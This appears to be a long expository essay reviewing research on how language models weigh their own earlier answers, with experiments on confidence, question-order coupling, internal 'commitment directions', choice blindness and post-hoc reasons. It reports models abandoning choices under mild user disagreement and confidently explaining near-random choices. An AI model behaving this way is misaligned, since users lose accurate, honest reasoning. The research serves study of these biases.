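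In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on where the answer appears. They presented each option of four-option exam questions as the answer, once in an assistant turn and once in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. On average, six open models were 16 to 27 points more confident in answers in the assistant turn, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points more confident. Since only one option can be right, confidence in the four should add up to 100 per cent. It added up to roughly 135 to 243 per cent for answers in the user's message and 198 to 315 per cent for answers in the assistant turn.

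Selection cannot explain the result, because every option was used as the answer, including those the model would never have picked. The models also trusted the user's answers less than answers presented as their own, which is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce. However, the prompts that asked for a percentage also said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

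A high rating also does not necessarily mean that a model estimates its answer is likely to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. He later showed them their answers and asked whether to pass each one on to a user or say "I don't know". He tested four models on two sets of questions, and in seven of the eight combinations the verbal rating predicted this later decision clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Confidence read from the token probabilities of the first answer did not consistently predict the decision better than it predicted correctness. The higher verbal ratings that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found could therefore reflect a greater readiness to stand by an answer when it appears in the assistant turn.

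Two other experiments varied only who a view was attributed to. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale. They added a line to the prompt saying that someone had previously taken a position the model did not normally take. The models were more inclined to adopt the position when the line described it as their own previous answer than when it named the user or another AI. Attributing a position to the model itself had a much weaker effect in the newer models, so the strength of the bias in older models may be a poor guide to current ones.

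*Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven models an argument against their current answer. When told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average than when the same argument was anonymous, and the increase appeared in all seven. This suggests that models give extra weight to a text labelled as their own, whichever side it supports. A model would then keep its first answer because that answer is usually labelled as its own, and a conflicting text with the same label could make it change its answer.

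Ni's replay experiment fits this explanation less well. Qwen3.5-27B's earlier worked solutions protected its correct answers from bad advice even when Ni attributed the solutions to another participant, whereas in the latitude experiment, crediting the answer to another model removed the protection entirely. The replayed solutions also protected wrong answers from correction. A note giving the correct answer fixed 80 per cent of the model's wrong first answers when nothing was replayed, but only 23 per cent when the model saw its earlier solution.

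The two experiments used different models and questions, and Ni moved the quoted solution into the user's message, whereas the latitude experiment apparently left the answer where it was. But Ni's replays also contained reasoning, while the answer in the latitude experiment was a single letter. A model that sees only "b" has nothing to judge it by except who gave it. Three paragraphs on Aldern's delivery record can persuade a reader who doesn't know who wrote them, and they also contain claims that the news of missed deliveries might refute. The buyer can't tell from the latitude results whether such reasons would make the model more likely to keep its answer than a letter does, or would give it more to reconsider.

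## How one answer shifts the answer to a different question

In the experiments with latitudes and exam questions, a model answered the same question twice. A buyer who has just read the case for Aldern is more likely to ask something new, such as whether Aldern is good value or could handle a larger order. The recommendation may also influence the model's answers to these questions.

The order of questions affects people too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50 per cent of people who were asked about him first and 57 per cent of those who were asked about Gore first. Gore's figure was 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came second.

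These figures are close to what we would see if 40 per cent of people repeated their answer about the first man and the rest judged the second on his merits. Gore would then fall from 68 to about 61 per cent, and Clinton would rise from 50 to about 57. Earlier research that Kang cites rejected this crude rule as a general account of survey answers. It is still worth checking for in language models, because a model that merely repeated its previous answer could appear to be standing by its opinions.

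### Is chess a sport?

Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The models have between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. Nineteen are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions and act as assistants. The other three are base models without that training.

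The questions cover 120 entities, divided equally among activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each category has six yes/no questions that apply to all its members. For activities, they include whether the activity is a sport, whether it is dangerous and whether it is mainly a hobby. Six questions make 15 pairs, and Armstrong asked each pair in both orders, giving 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

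Each conversation begins with an instruction to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, using only the word Yes or No. A user turn asks the first question, an assistant turn contains a Yes or No that Armstrong inserted, and a second user turn asks a different question about the same entity. He then reads the log-odds of Yes for the second question from the model's scores. The coupling of a pair is the difference between the log-odds after each of the two inserted answers:

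coupling = log-odds(Yes to question 2, after Yes to question 1) − log-odds(Yes to question 2, after No to question 1)

One of his pairs asks "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The probabilities here are invented. Suppose the model says Yes to the hobby question with probability 0.25 after an inserted Yes to the sport question, and 0.50 after an inserted No. The log-odds are −1.10 and 0, so the coupling, their difference, is −1.10. Calling chess a sport has made the model less likely to call it mainly a hobby. If the second question asked whether chess is physically demanding, the probabilities might be 0.20 after Yes and 0.10 after No. The log-odds would then be −1.39 and −2.20, for a coupling of +0.81.

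A model that merely repeated itself would have positive coupling on every pair. Only Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models, behaved like this. Its probability of saying Yes to the second question differed by an average of 71 percentage points depending on the first answer. In the other 21 models, the average difference was between 6 and 22 points, and all of them had both positive and negative couplings.

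Coupling compares Yes with No, so it doesn't show which answer shifted the odds. The −1.10 in the chess example could come from the Yes lowering the odds, the No raising them, or both.

A large coupling also does not necessarily change the model's answer. Given the second question on its own, the instruction-tuned models assigned their answer a probability of at least 0.99 in about two-thirds of the pairs. A shift of one unit in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.99 only to 0.97. Kang found similar near-certainty on 17 of 18 pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, also one of Armstrong's models. Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents should therefore be wary of treating these probabilities as a spread of opinion.

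### From the first answer to the second

Armstrong also investigated how the first answer affects the second inside the model. A model passes every token through a stack of layers and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes how each layer takes this list from the layer before and adds its own output. At the last token, the list after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The answer about sport can influence the answer about hobbies through these heads.

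The two versions of each conversation differ in exactly one token, the inserted answer. Up to that token the model's internal states are identical, so every later difference must originate there. Armstrong takes the list of numbers at the answer token when the answer is Yes and subtracts the list when it is No. He calls the result the commitment direction for that question:

commitment direction = state at the inserted Yes − state at the inserted No

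A list of numbers can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the commitment direction as an arrow from the No point to the Yes point. The arrow depends only on the first question, since the second has not yet appeared. Each question about chess has its own arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

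Pairs of questions with more similar arrows tended to have higher coupling. Across the 22 models, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by either measure gives the same order. Armstrong chose which layer to examine using half of the entities and calculated the correlations on the other half, so the correlations can't be the result of choosing a layer that happened to fit the data they were calculated on. The correlations fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after he allowed for similarity in the questions' wording and in the model's state before it answered.

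The prediction was least accurate when the model was less than 90 per cent sure of its answer to the second question, which is when a shift is most likely to change the answer. The correlation averaged 0.53 in these cases, compared with 0.75 when the model was at least 99 per cent sure. Cosine similarity is also the same in both orders, so it cannot explain why asking about sport first might have a different effect from asking about hobbies first.

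To test whether the arrows cause the coupling, Armstrong averaged the arrows from many questions into one shared direction for each model. He then removed, or "ablated", this direction by replacing each internal state's distance along it with the average distance in ordinary Wikipedia text, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. He did this at every token, across the layers where information about the first answer reaches later tokens.

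Ablating a single direction left at most 15 per cent of the coupling in any model, or 17 per cent when pairs with different levels of confidence were analysed separately. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left between 75 and 106 per cent. Most of the effect therefore depends on that single direction, whether the questions concern chess, tomatoes or politicians.

These percentages describe a trend across many pairs. Armstrong plots the coupling after ablation against the coupling before it and reports the slope of the best-fitting line. Even with a slope of 0.17, some pairs may have lost less than 83 per cent of their coupling, and others may have gained a shift unrelated to the original one.

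He also tried adding a question's arrow to the No conversation instead of removing it, at the answer token in one middle or late layer. This moved the second answer part of the way to what it would have been after a Yes. He then split each arrow into two parts, one along a shared direction calculated only from the other three groups of entities and one specific to the question. The shared part had more effect than the specific part in every model except Gemma-2-27B.

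### When one Yes makes another less likely

Models differ much more in how their later parts respond to the shared direction. In seven of the models, including the three smallest instruction-tuned ones and all three base models, ten attention heads reproduced the whole coupling. In the two largest models, which have thousands of heads, the ten most important reproduced only 28 to 40 per cent. Researchers who find the responsible heads in a small model can't assume that a few similar heads do the same job in a large one.

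Instruction tuning also changes the response. Armstrong moved the model's state a fixed distance along the shared direction, towards Yes, and recorded how the answer to each second question changed. In two of the three base models, every question moved towards Yes. After instruction tuning, more questions moved towards No:

| Base model and tuned version | Pairs with positive coupling, base → tuned | Questions that moved towards No, base → tuned |
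|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B → Instruct | 93% → 48% | 0% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Instruct | 63% → 44% | 21% → 43% |
| Qwen3-4B → first tuned release | 74% → 52% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B → Instruct-2507 | 74% → 12% | 0% → 96% |

The models in the last two rows share a base model, so its developer's later training must account for the difference between 52 and 12 per cent. With only three base models, the comparison can't show which parts of that training matter.

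In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the prompt at the start of the conversation can reverse the effect. Coupling was positive in 12 per cent of pairs when the prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81 per cent when it told the model to answer as a helpful assistant. Under the assistant prompt, the ten heads that had mattered most under the survey prompt pushed the second answer in the opposite direction. In five other models, Armstrong found that largely the same heads mattered under both prompts.

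Kang also found that this model's order effects depend heavily on its assigned role. Reversing the order of one pair of questions changed the two answers by a combined 1 percentage point when the model was prompted for a direct evaluation, and by 100 points when it was prompted to answer as a survey respondent.

A model can be influenced by an earlier answer without agreeing with it. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling, so an inserted Yes usually made a second Yes less likely. Some negative couplings are still consistent with the first answer. For example, someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable.

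Other negative couplings are harder to explain this way. For animals and social groups, five of the six questions are about favourable traits, such as whether most nurses are honest or competent. Pairs of these favourable questions about animals or social groups make up a third of all pairs. Even if every positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 under the survey prompt came from this third, roughly six in ten of its pairs would still be negative, meaning that a favourable first answer made a favourable second answer less likely.

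A model could shift away from its earlier opinions because it was imitating a real respondent with mixed views, or for some reason unrelated to opinions. The shift alone doesn't show which. A researcher would first need to decide, for each pair of questions, how a consistent person should answer the second after answering the first.

### What removing the direction costs

Removing the shared direction also made some models worse at other tasks, which suggests that it does more than carry commitments from one question to the next. Armstrong tested for this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Removing the direction raised perplexity by at most 9 per cent in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but by 44 to 86 per cent in three Qwen3 models. Gemma-2-27B's perplexity rose to 15 times its normal value, and its score on a general-knowledge exam fell by 23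 percentage points.

Most of this damage came from altering the first token in the context. Many models give that token much of their attention, whatever it is, and store unusually large numbers there. When Armstrong left the first token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3 per cent in 18 of the 19 models and by 10 per cent in Gemma-2-27B. At most 14 per cent of the coupling remained in any model.

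Ablation also changed the models' answers to single questions, even when it left the first token alone. It reversed 40 per cent of these answers in Qwen3-1.7B, 34 per cent in Qwen3-4B, 22 per cent in Qwen2.5-0.5B and no more than 10 per cent in any of the other 16 models. These conversations contained no earlier answer for the model to be committed to. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, and he advises against using the ablation in practice without testing it on the intended task.

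He did not test ablation on tasks that require consistency. If a model has written to the buyer that Aldern can't deliver before June, it should answer No when the buyer asks whether the valves will arrive in May. Ablation might weaken this useful influence of one answer on another along with the unwanted kind.

### Commitment or exposure

Armstrong never puts the same Yes or No in a user turn or attributes it to another speaker, so his experiment cannot show whether the shift comes from the model's commitment to its own answer or just from having that answer in its context.

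The evidence from inside the models doesn't settle the matter either. A commitment direction includes everything that differs between a model's state after Yes and its state after No, and much of that may be unrelated to who gave the answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found directions for several biases that come from cues in the prompt. Removing such a direction restored the correct answer in 7 to 20 per cent of the cases in which the cue had changed it, compared with under 5 per cent for a random direction. So a direction can affect a model's answers even when the influence comes from something other than the model's own words.

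The name researchers give a direction can also be misleading. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined directions that separate true statements from false ones. In early layers, these directions mostly reflected whether a sentence was affirmative or negated, and a direction that tracked truth became dominant only in the middle layers. A direction defined as Yes minus No might similarly capture the answer word more than any position the model has taken.

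*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that the single token of a yes/no answer combines the verdict, the word that expresses it, and that word's place in the printed list of options. Armstrong dealt with the order of the options by averaging over prompts that listed Yes first and prompts that listed No first. He also ran six models on True and False instead of Yes and No, but this only replaced one pair of words with another. To separate the word from the verdict, he could have included reversed questions such as "Is it wrong to call chess a sport?", where No expresses the verdict that Yes expressed in the original question.

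Kang's results suggest that it is worth testing pairs of questions with the answer letters swapped. In 13 of the 18 pairs, the letters A and B stood for the possible answers, and Kang's study ran each of these pairs twice, swapping the letters the second time. For one pair, reversing the order of the questions changed the two answers by a combined 146 percentage points with one assignment of letters and by 3 points with the other.

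To test whether merely seeing the Yes shifts the later answer, an experiment could keep the Yes and change its source. For example, the user's message could say that another respondent answered Yes when asked whether chess is a sport. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) uses suitable controls, placing the same wrong answer in a retrieved reference, an unknown webpage or a corrupted log. In another version, six identical lines state the answer and only a short prefix naming the source changes. Ni made a similar comparison when he asked a question again. In one condition the model's previous turn contained only its answer letter, and in another the user's message said that another participant had given that answer.

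With access to the model's internal states, researchers could make the test more informative by removing Armstrong's shared direction when the Yes comes from another respondent. If that Yes then loses its influence, the direction probably carries answers in general. If removing the direction eliminates the influence of a Yes in the assistant turn but not of one from another respondent, that would be much better evidence of a mechanism specific to the model's own answers.

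The inserted answers also limit what the experiment shows about ordinary conversations. Every question appears as a first question as well as a second one, so in about two-thirds of cases the model would almost never have given one of the two inserted answers. Coupling gives both answers equal weight. Kang also inserts both, but weights each by the model's probability of giving it, which is closer to what a user would see.

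None of the inserted answers came with reasons, and the models had to reply in one word without hidden reasoning. A bare Yes to "Is Aldern the better supplier?" gives the model only a verdict to carry over to the next question. An answer with three paragraphs about Aldern's delivery record would also contain claims relevant to some questions and not others. Those claims might make the model more confident that Aldern could handle a larger order but have little effect on whether it thinks Aldern is cheap.

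## What written reasons add to a bare answer

A model that has written three paragraphs of reasons for answering "Aldern" could be less likely to change its answer than one that wrote only the name, because the reasons might still support Aldern after the evidence behind them is gone. It could also be more likely to change its answer, because the reasons show what the news of missed deliveries contradicts. Psychologists have studied the first possibility in people since the 1970s.

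### People who explain a finding

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave students false feedback about their success at a task, then told them the feedback had been random. The students' views of their own ability could persist after this correction. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, asked whether beliefs about the world persist in the same way, and whether writing an explanation contributes to this.

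In their first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each man's answers to five dilemmas that had a risky and a cautious option. In one version the successful man took the risks, and in the other the unsuccessful man did. Every student wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found between risk-taking and success. The researchers then told two-thirds of them that the relationship was invented, that their version had been chosen at random, and that nobody running the experiment knew the true relationship. Another ten students did not learn who had succeeded and wrote no explanation.

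Finally, all the students estimated what percentage of risky choices successful and failed firefighters would make. The table shows the average estimate for successful firefighters minus the average for failures:

| Version of the case material | No correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The risk-taker succeeded | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| The risk-taker failed | −14.2 | −1.3 |

The correction reduced the gap between the two versions from 66 points to 37, so more than half of it remained. On the other two measures, about 71 per cent remained. Anderson and colleagues argue that a belief should return to its starting point once a person learns that all the evidence for it was worthless. The ten students who never learned which man had succeeded averaged 25.5, and neither corrected group's average returned to that figure.

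Since every student who learned which man had succeeded also wrote an explanation, these averages can't show whether explaining made a difference. The researchers therefore compared the quality of each explanation with the strength of the belief that remained. In a second experiment, they asked only some of the students to explain. They concluded from both results that explaining was part of why the belief persisted.

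Their proposed mechanism is that a causal explanation can remain plausible after the evidence that prompted it is discredited. A scientist who has worked out why early humans might have lived in a region will still find it plausible that they did after the fossils turn out to be worthless as evidence. In the supplier case, the model might have explained Aldern's delivery record by pointing to its warehouse near the port. If the record proves to be a clerical error, the warehouse is still a reason to expect quick deliveries.

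This mechanism doesn't depend on attachment to one's own words, since a colleague who read the argument about the warehouse would be left with the same reason. Anderson and colleagues compared people who explained with people who didn't, but gave nobody an explanation written by someone else. Their result is therefore a precedent for an exposure effect and may or may not be one for self-commitment.

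Experiments on hypothetical events also suggest that explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely even to people who have not committed to a position they might want to defend. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They rated the event as more likely after explaining it, even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another experiment, people who explained why they might succeed at a future anagram task became more confident that they would. One study found that beliefs produced by explaining were still stronger a week later.

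The usual account is that people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can think of reasons for it, and an explanation makes the reasons on one side easier to recall. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, argued that simply imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely, even without reasons. Carroll tested this by asking students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election.

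Hirt and Markman also describe a rival account by the psychologist Derek Koehler, who proposed that people who explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true and interpret the evidence accordingly. The two accounts lead to different predictions for the buyer. If the explanation only makes reasons for Aldern easier to find, the news of missed deliveries should carry the same weight as it would have without the explanation, but there will be more reasons to set against it. If Koehler is right, the news itself should carry less weight, because two late deliveries seem like an exception to someone who is assuming that Aldern is reliable.

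One way to reduce the bias is to have people explain a different outcome as well. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman found that this worked even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, although the effect depended on how plausible the second outcome was. This is easier to explain if the bias comes from considering too few alternatives than if it comes from loyalty to a position, since it isn't clear why writing a second explanation would weaken someone's loyalty to the first.

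Reasons also influence people who only read them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people explanations that language models had written for their answers and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Three paragraphs of reasons might likewise influence a model more than a bare "Aldern" partly because they are longer, so experiments on models need to control for length.

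### Defending a choice one never made

People will also explain choices they didn't make. In experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one before asking for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. When the experimenters reversed people's answers to moral questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

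Wu also cites evidence that preferences for swapped faces carried over into later choices, and that secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. This evidence is closer to the buyer's worry than the firefighter result is, because it concerns a second choice. But the participants gave reasons and also believed they had made the original choice, so either could have caused the effect.

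Wu repeated the procedure with 50 people who compared pairs of AI-written responses. In 4 of each person's 20 comparisons, Wu presented the rejected response on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 9 per cent of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

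However, not all of the 91 per cent who raised no objection had adopted the swapped choice. Of the 200 justifications, 42 drew on the content of the swapped response, 69 drew on the response the person had actually chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. Many participants seem to have kept their original reasons in mind and just not complained.

A language model's position differs because its first answer usually stays in the conversation, where the model can reread it. Wu tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. The next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent.

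In another version, the models' first turns contained only the label of the chosen response, without reasons. Four of the fifteen models then accepted the false account significantly more often. The acceptance rate for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. One model accepted the false account less often, and six caught nearly every false account in both versions. Wu plots the results for the remaining four but does not describe them.

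### Binding the model or helping it look up its choice

The DeepSeek-R1 figures are weaker evidence than they seem that reasons hold a model to its choice. The second message in this experiment falsely claims that the model preferred Response A. To correct this, the model only has to find its earlier choice in the conversation, even if it no longer prefers B. That choice is easy to miss when it is a single "B", but a paragraph that names Response B several times and lists its merits is hard to reconcile with the false claim.

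Wu favours the explanation that some models detect the false claim by matching it against the text of their first turn, and fail when there is little text to match. On this account, the six models that did well in both versions have a more robust way of retrieving their choice. DeepSeek-R1 had particularly little text to match in the second version, because Wu removed its hidden reasoning from the conversation, leaving only the label.

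Another result suggests that the reasons did little to bind the models. In a separate condition, the second message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which Wu had clean data, the median model abandoned its choice in 91.4 per cent of trials, even though its own reasons were still in context. Many models that had refused to accept a false account of their choice gave up the choice itself when a user mildly disagreed.

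This doesn't prove that the reasons had no binding effect. Wu compares first turns with and without reasons only for the calm false account, so without written reasons the models might have given way to pressure even more often. Giving way was also easy, because many pairs had no clearly better response. The dataset's researchers agreed with its human labels only about 63 per cent of the time.

Replacing the reasons with a passage of the same length that only repeats "I chose Response B" would help separate the two explanations. If this passage protected DeepSeek-R1 as well as its reasons did, the reasons must have worked as a reminder. Changing the final question to ask which response is better now, without any claim about the past, would show whether the model still holds its view.

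Wu found that models accepted the false account more readily when their original preference was weak. However, Wu classed a preference as strong if it matched the human label in the dataset and weak if it didn't. A model can be very sure of a choice that the human annotator rejected, so this result is only indirect evidence about the model's certainty.

### Reasons for a choice that chance made

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report or explanation of a choice as proof that the choice or the reason already existed. He tested this by turning his imagined guessing game into an experiment with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

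Shkolnikov gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". His software wrote the "DONE" itself, so, as in the imagined version, no game had its own choice at that point. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten options. In a comparison condition, where the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability.

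He also let random sampling pick an option and left that pick in the conversation. The models' later preferences matched it in about 99 per cent of cases. Since only chance had favoured that option, a different draw would almost certainly have led the model to report a different choice just as firmly.

When Shkolnikov asked the models why they had chosen an option, their explanations also matched whichever option sampling had picked. In a control condition, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, and the models gave that reason. A model can therefore repeat a reason that someone else has put in its context, or make one up for a choice that had none.

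In the guessing game, a bare number already fixed the later answer about 99 per cent of the time, so adding reasons could hardly make the model more likely to stick to its choice. The buyer, however, wants a new decision in the light of new facts, not a report of which option the model chose earlier. A model could remember that it recommended Aldern and still switch to Brook.

Comparing this result with Wu's suggests that reasons may be most useful for helping a model keep track of its choice when someone misdescribes that choice. In the guessing game, where the question was neutral, a bare number was enough for this, but DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its bare label about half the time. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a conjecture.

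### Answers that settle before the model states them

Some answers do not depend on random sampling at the moment they are written. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how early a model's preference for its eventual answer becomes stable. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it write five lines, with the verdict at the end. At every token before the verdict, they computed the log-odds of yes from the probabilities of continuations with a yes verdict and those with a no verdict.

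The answer counted as settled from the first point at which the log-odds favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88), after which it never lost the lead. On average, the answer settled 17 tokens before the verdict appeared in the text, at about token 43. In a different task, where the model judged which of two sums was larger, the answer settled 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, at about token 37, so nearly all of the text came after the preference was stable.

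The model's early preferences were sometimes wrong. It got the comparison task right 84 per cent of the time, but it also settled early on eight of its wrong answers, on average about 19 tokens before they appeared.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the written reasoning was a sham. In the even-sums task, the model may have settled the answer by doing the arithmetic in its first lines. Their main experiment used one small model, which solved simple problems and always chose the most likely token. When they altered the model's internal state to change the measured preference, the written answer did not reliably change, so that preference may not control the answer.

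These results are compatible with the guessing game. Arithmetic questions have answers, and every run that starts from the same state has the same leaning before the verdict appears. In the guessing game, the runs were identical until sampling separated them. The choice of supplier could resemble either case. A model that would recommend Aldern in 95 per cent of draws has a clear leaning before it names a supplier. A model that would do so in 55 per cent of draws has hardly any, and if it names Aldern first and explains afterwards, it will spend three paragraphs arguing confidently for a choice that was close to random. The buyer could not tell from the explanation which kind of model wrote it, and in both cases the explanation stays in the conversation for the next decision.

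### How a request for reasons changes the choice

Asking a model for reasons can change the choice it makes. This complicates a simple test of what reasons add, which is to ask some copies of a model for a choice with reasons and others for a choice alone, then compare how often each group later changes its choice.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles, such as an 80 per cent chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. Some versions offered gains and others losses, and some replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs. The researchers asked for the letter of the preferred option alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They then compared the models' choices with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

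The researchers distinguish conversational models from models trained for mathematical reasoning. The conversational models' choices depended on what the prompt asked them to write. Asking for one sentence usually brought their choices closer to the ideal chooser's, but asking for mathematics often moved them away again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, since both requests made it less like the ideal chooser. Four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models, and the other two changed only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

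Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish between explanations written before the choice and those written after it. The order matters because a model can't be influenced by text it hasn't written yet. If it gives the answer letter first, only the request for an explanation can have affected the visible choice, whereas if it writes the explanation first, the reasons themselves may have changed the choice.

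Wu's comparison has the same weakness. The models in the label-only version never wrote any reasons, although the paper's abstract describes the experiment as removing reasons from the context. Their original choices may therefore have been different or less decisive, which alone could have made some models easier to mislead.

Researchers can avoid this problem by letting the model choose before they mention reasons. They can then copy the conversation and ask for an explanation in one copy and unrelated text of the same length in the other. Both copies would contain the same choice, so any later difference would come from the explanation or the request for it.

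A rationale also normally repeats its conclusion, so adding reasons adds more mentions of "Aldern". Shkolnikov had a similar problem in an experiment on concealment, where the models reasoned before he measured their preference. About 87 per cent of their reasoning texts stated the eventual answer, so he was partly measuring the models' consistency with an answer they had already given. He cut each text just before the first sentence that committed to an answer, and still found the effect he was studying. Researchers could cut the case for Aldern in the same way and compare the remaining reasons with a bare verdict.

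### A model's own reasons against supplied ones

None of these experiments tests whether a model's new choice depends on whether it was given its own rationale or another author's rationale for the same option. In Wu's first turns, the model wrote all the reasons, and the calm follow-up question was about the past. Shkolnikov supplied a reason in one control, but he tested whether the model could repeat it. Ni's replay experiment did measure a new choice, and attributing the model's worked solution to another participant made no detectable difference. However, the model had always written that solution.

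There is good evidence that written reasons can influence the people who write or read them, and some evidence that they help certain models keep track of a choice. It is not yet known whether a model sticks to a choice more firmly when it wrote the reasons itself than when equally good reasons came from someone else.

A direct test would cross the author of the rationale with its place in the conversation, as in the five-condition design, and add a condition in which the model's earlier turn contains only "Aldern". If reasons work mainly as a reminder, they should help when the buyer misremembers the recommendation but make little difference when the buyer asks for a new choice. If they work by persuasion, a colleague's rationale should have about as much influence as the model's own. If the model is especially bound by its own reasons, the same rationale should have a larger effect when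 it appears as the model's own.

The firefighter experiment suggests adding a condition in which the buyer, instead of reporting two missed deliveries, says that the delivery figures in the file belonged to a different company. It is hard to say how far two missed deliveries should lower the probability of choosing Aldern. But if the figures turn out to be worthless, the model should choose as it would have without seeing them, which researchers can measure directly by running the same model on the same file with the figures removed.

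If the model still favoured Aldern too much after the correction, the rationale could be responsible, perhaps because it contains an argument the correction left intact, like the one about the warehouse. That argument should have the same effect in a colleague's memo. But a rationale that rests entirely on the delivery record states what the recommendation depended on, so a model shown the rationale might abandon Aldern more readily than one shown only the name.

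## Arguing for a position and rating it afterwards

A buyer who expects the board to disagree might ask the model to write the best possible case for Brook, regardless of which supplier the model would recommend. The resulting memo doesn't show which supplier the model prefers. If the buyer then asks the model to rate the two suppliers, it should give the memo weight only for the good reasons it contains. Social psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1950s, and in many of their experiments, people who argued for a view they didn't hold moved towards it.

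### People who argue against their own view

In the best-known experiment, which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students did a dull task and then told the next student that it was interesting. Students who were paid one dollar for saying so later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who were paid twenty. In many later experiments, people instead write an essay against their own view, and researchers measure whether the view has changed. Psychologists call this method induced compliance.

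Festinger explained such results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. In the Harvard news article *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji recalls Festinger's example of a smoker who learns about the health risks. The smoker may keep smoking and find fault with the evidence, or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes. Someone who has praised a dull task can't take the praise back, so the easiest way to end the conflict is to decide that the task wasn't so dull. The better-paid students had less conflict to resolve because twenty dollars is a good enough reason for a small lie.

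Daryl Bem proposed a rival account, self-perception theory, in which people often work out their own attitudes by looking at what they have done, much as an outside observer would. Discomfort plays no part in this process. A student who praised the task for only one dollar would conclude that they must have liked it a little.

Both theories predict that people's attitudes will shift more if they feel free to refuse. In Festinger's theory, an order removes most of the conflict because the writer can blame whoever gave it, while in Bem's it makes the essay poor evidence of what the writer thinks. The predictions differ for essays that agree with the writer's existing view. These essays create no conflict, so under dissonance theory choice should make no difference, but under self-perception theory a person who freely writes one could still infer a stronger attitude from having done so. *A theoretical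 review of the Proteus effect*, which covers research on how people's avatars affect their behaviour, reports that psychologists later decided self-perception better describes people whose attitudes are vague, and dissonance applies to clear contradictions between belief and action.

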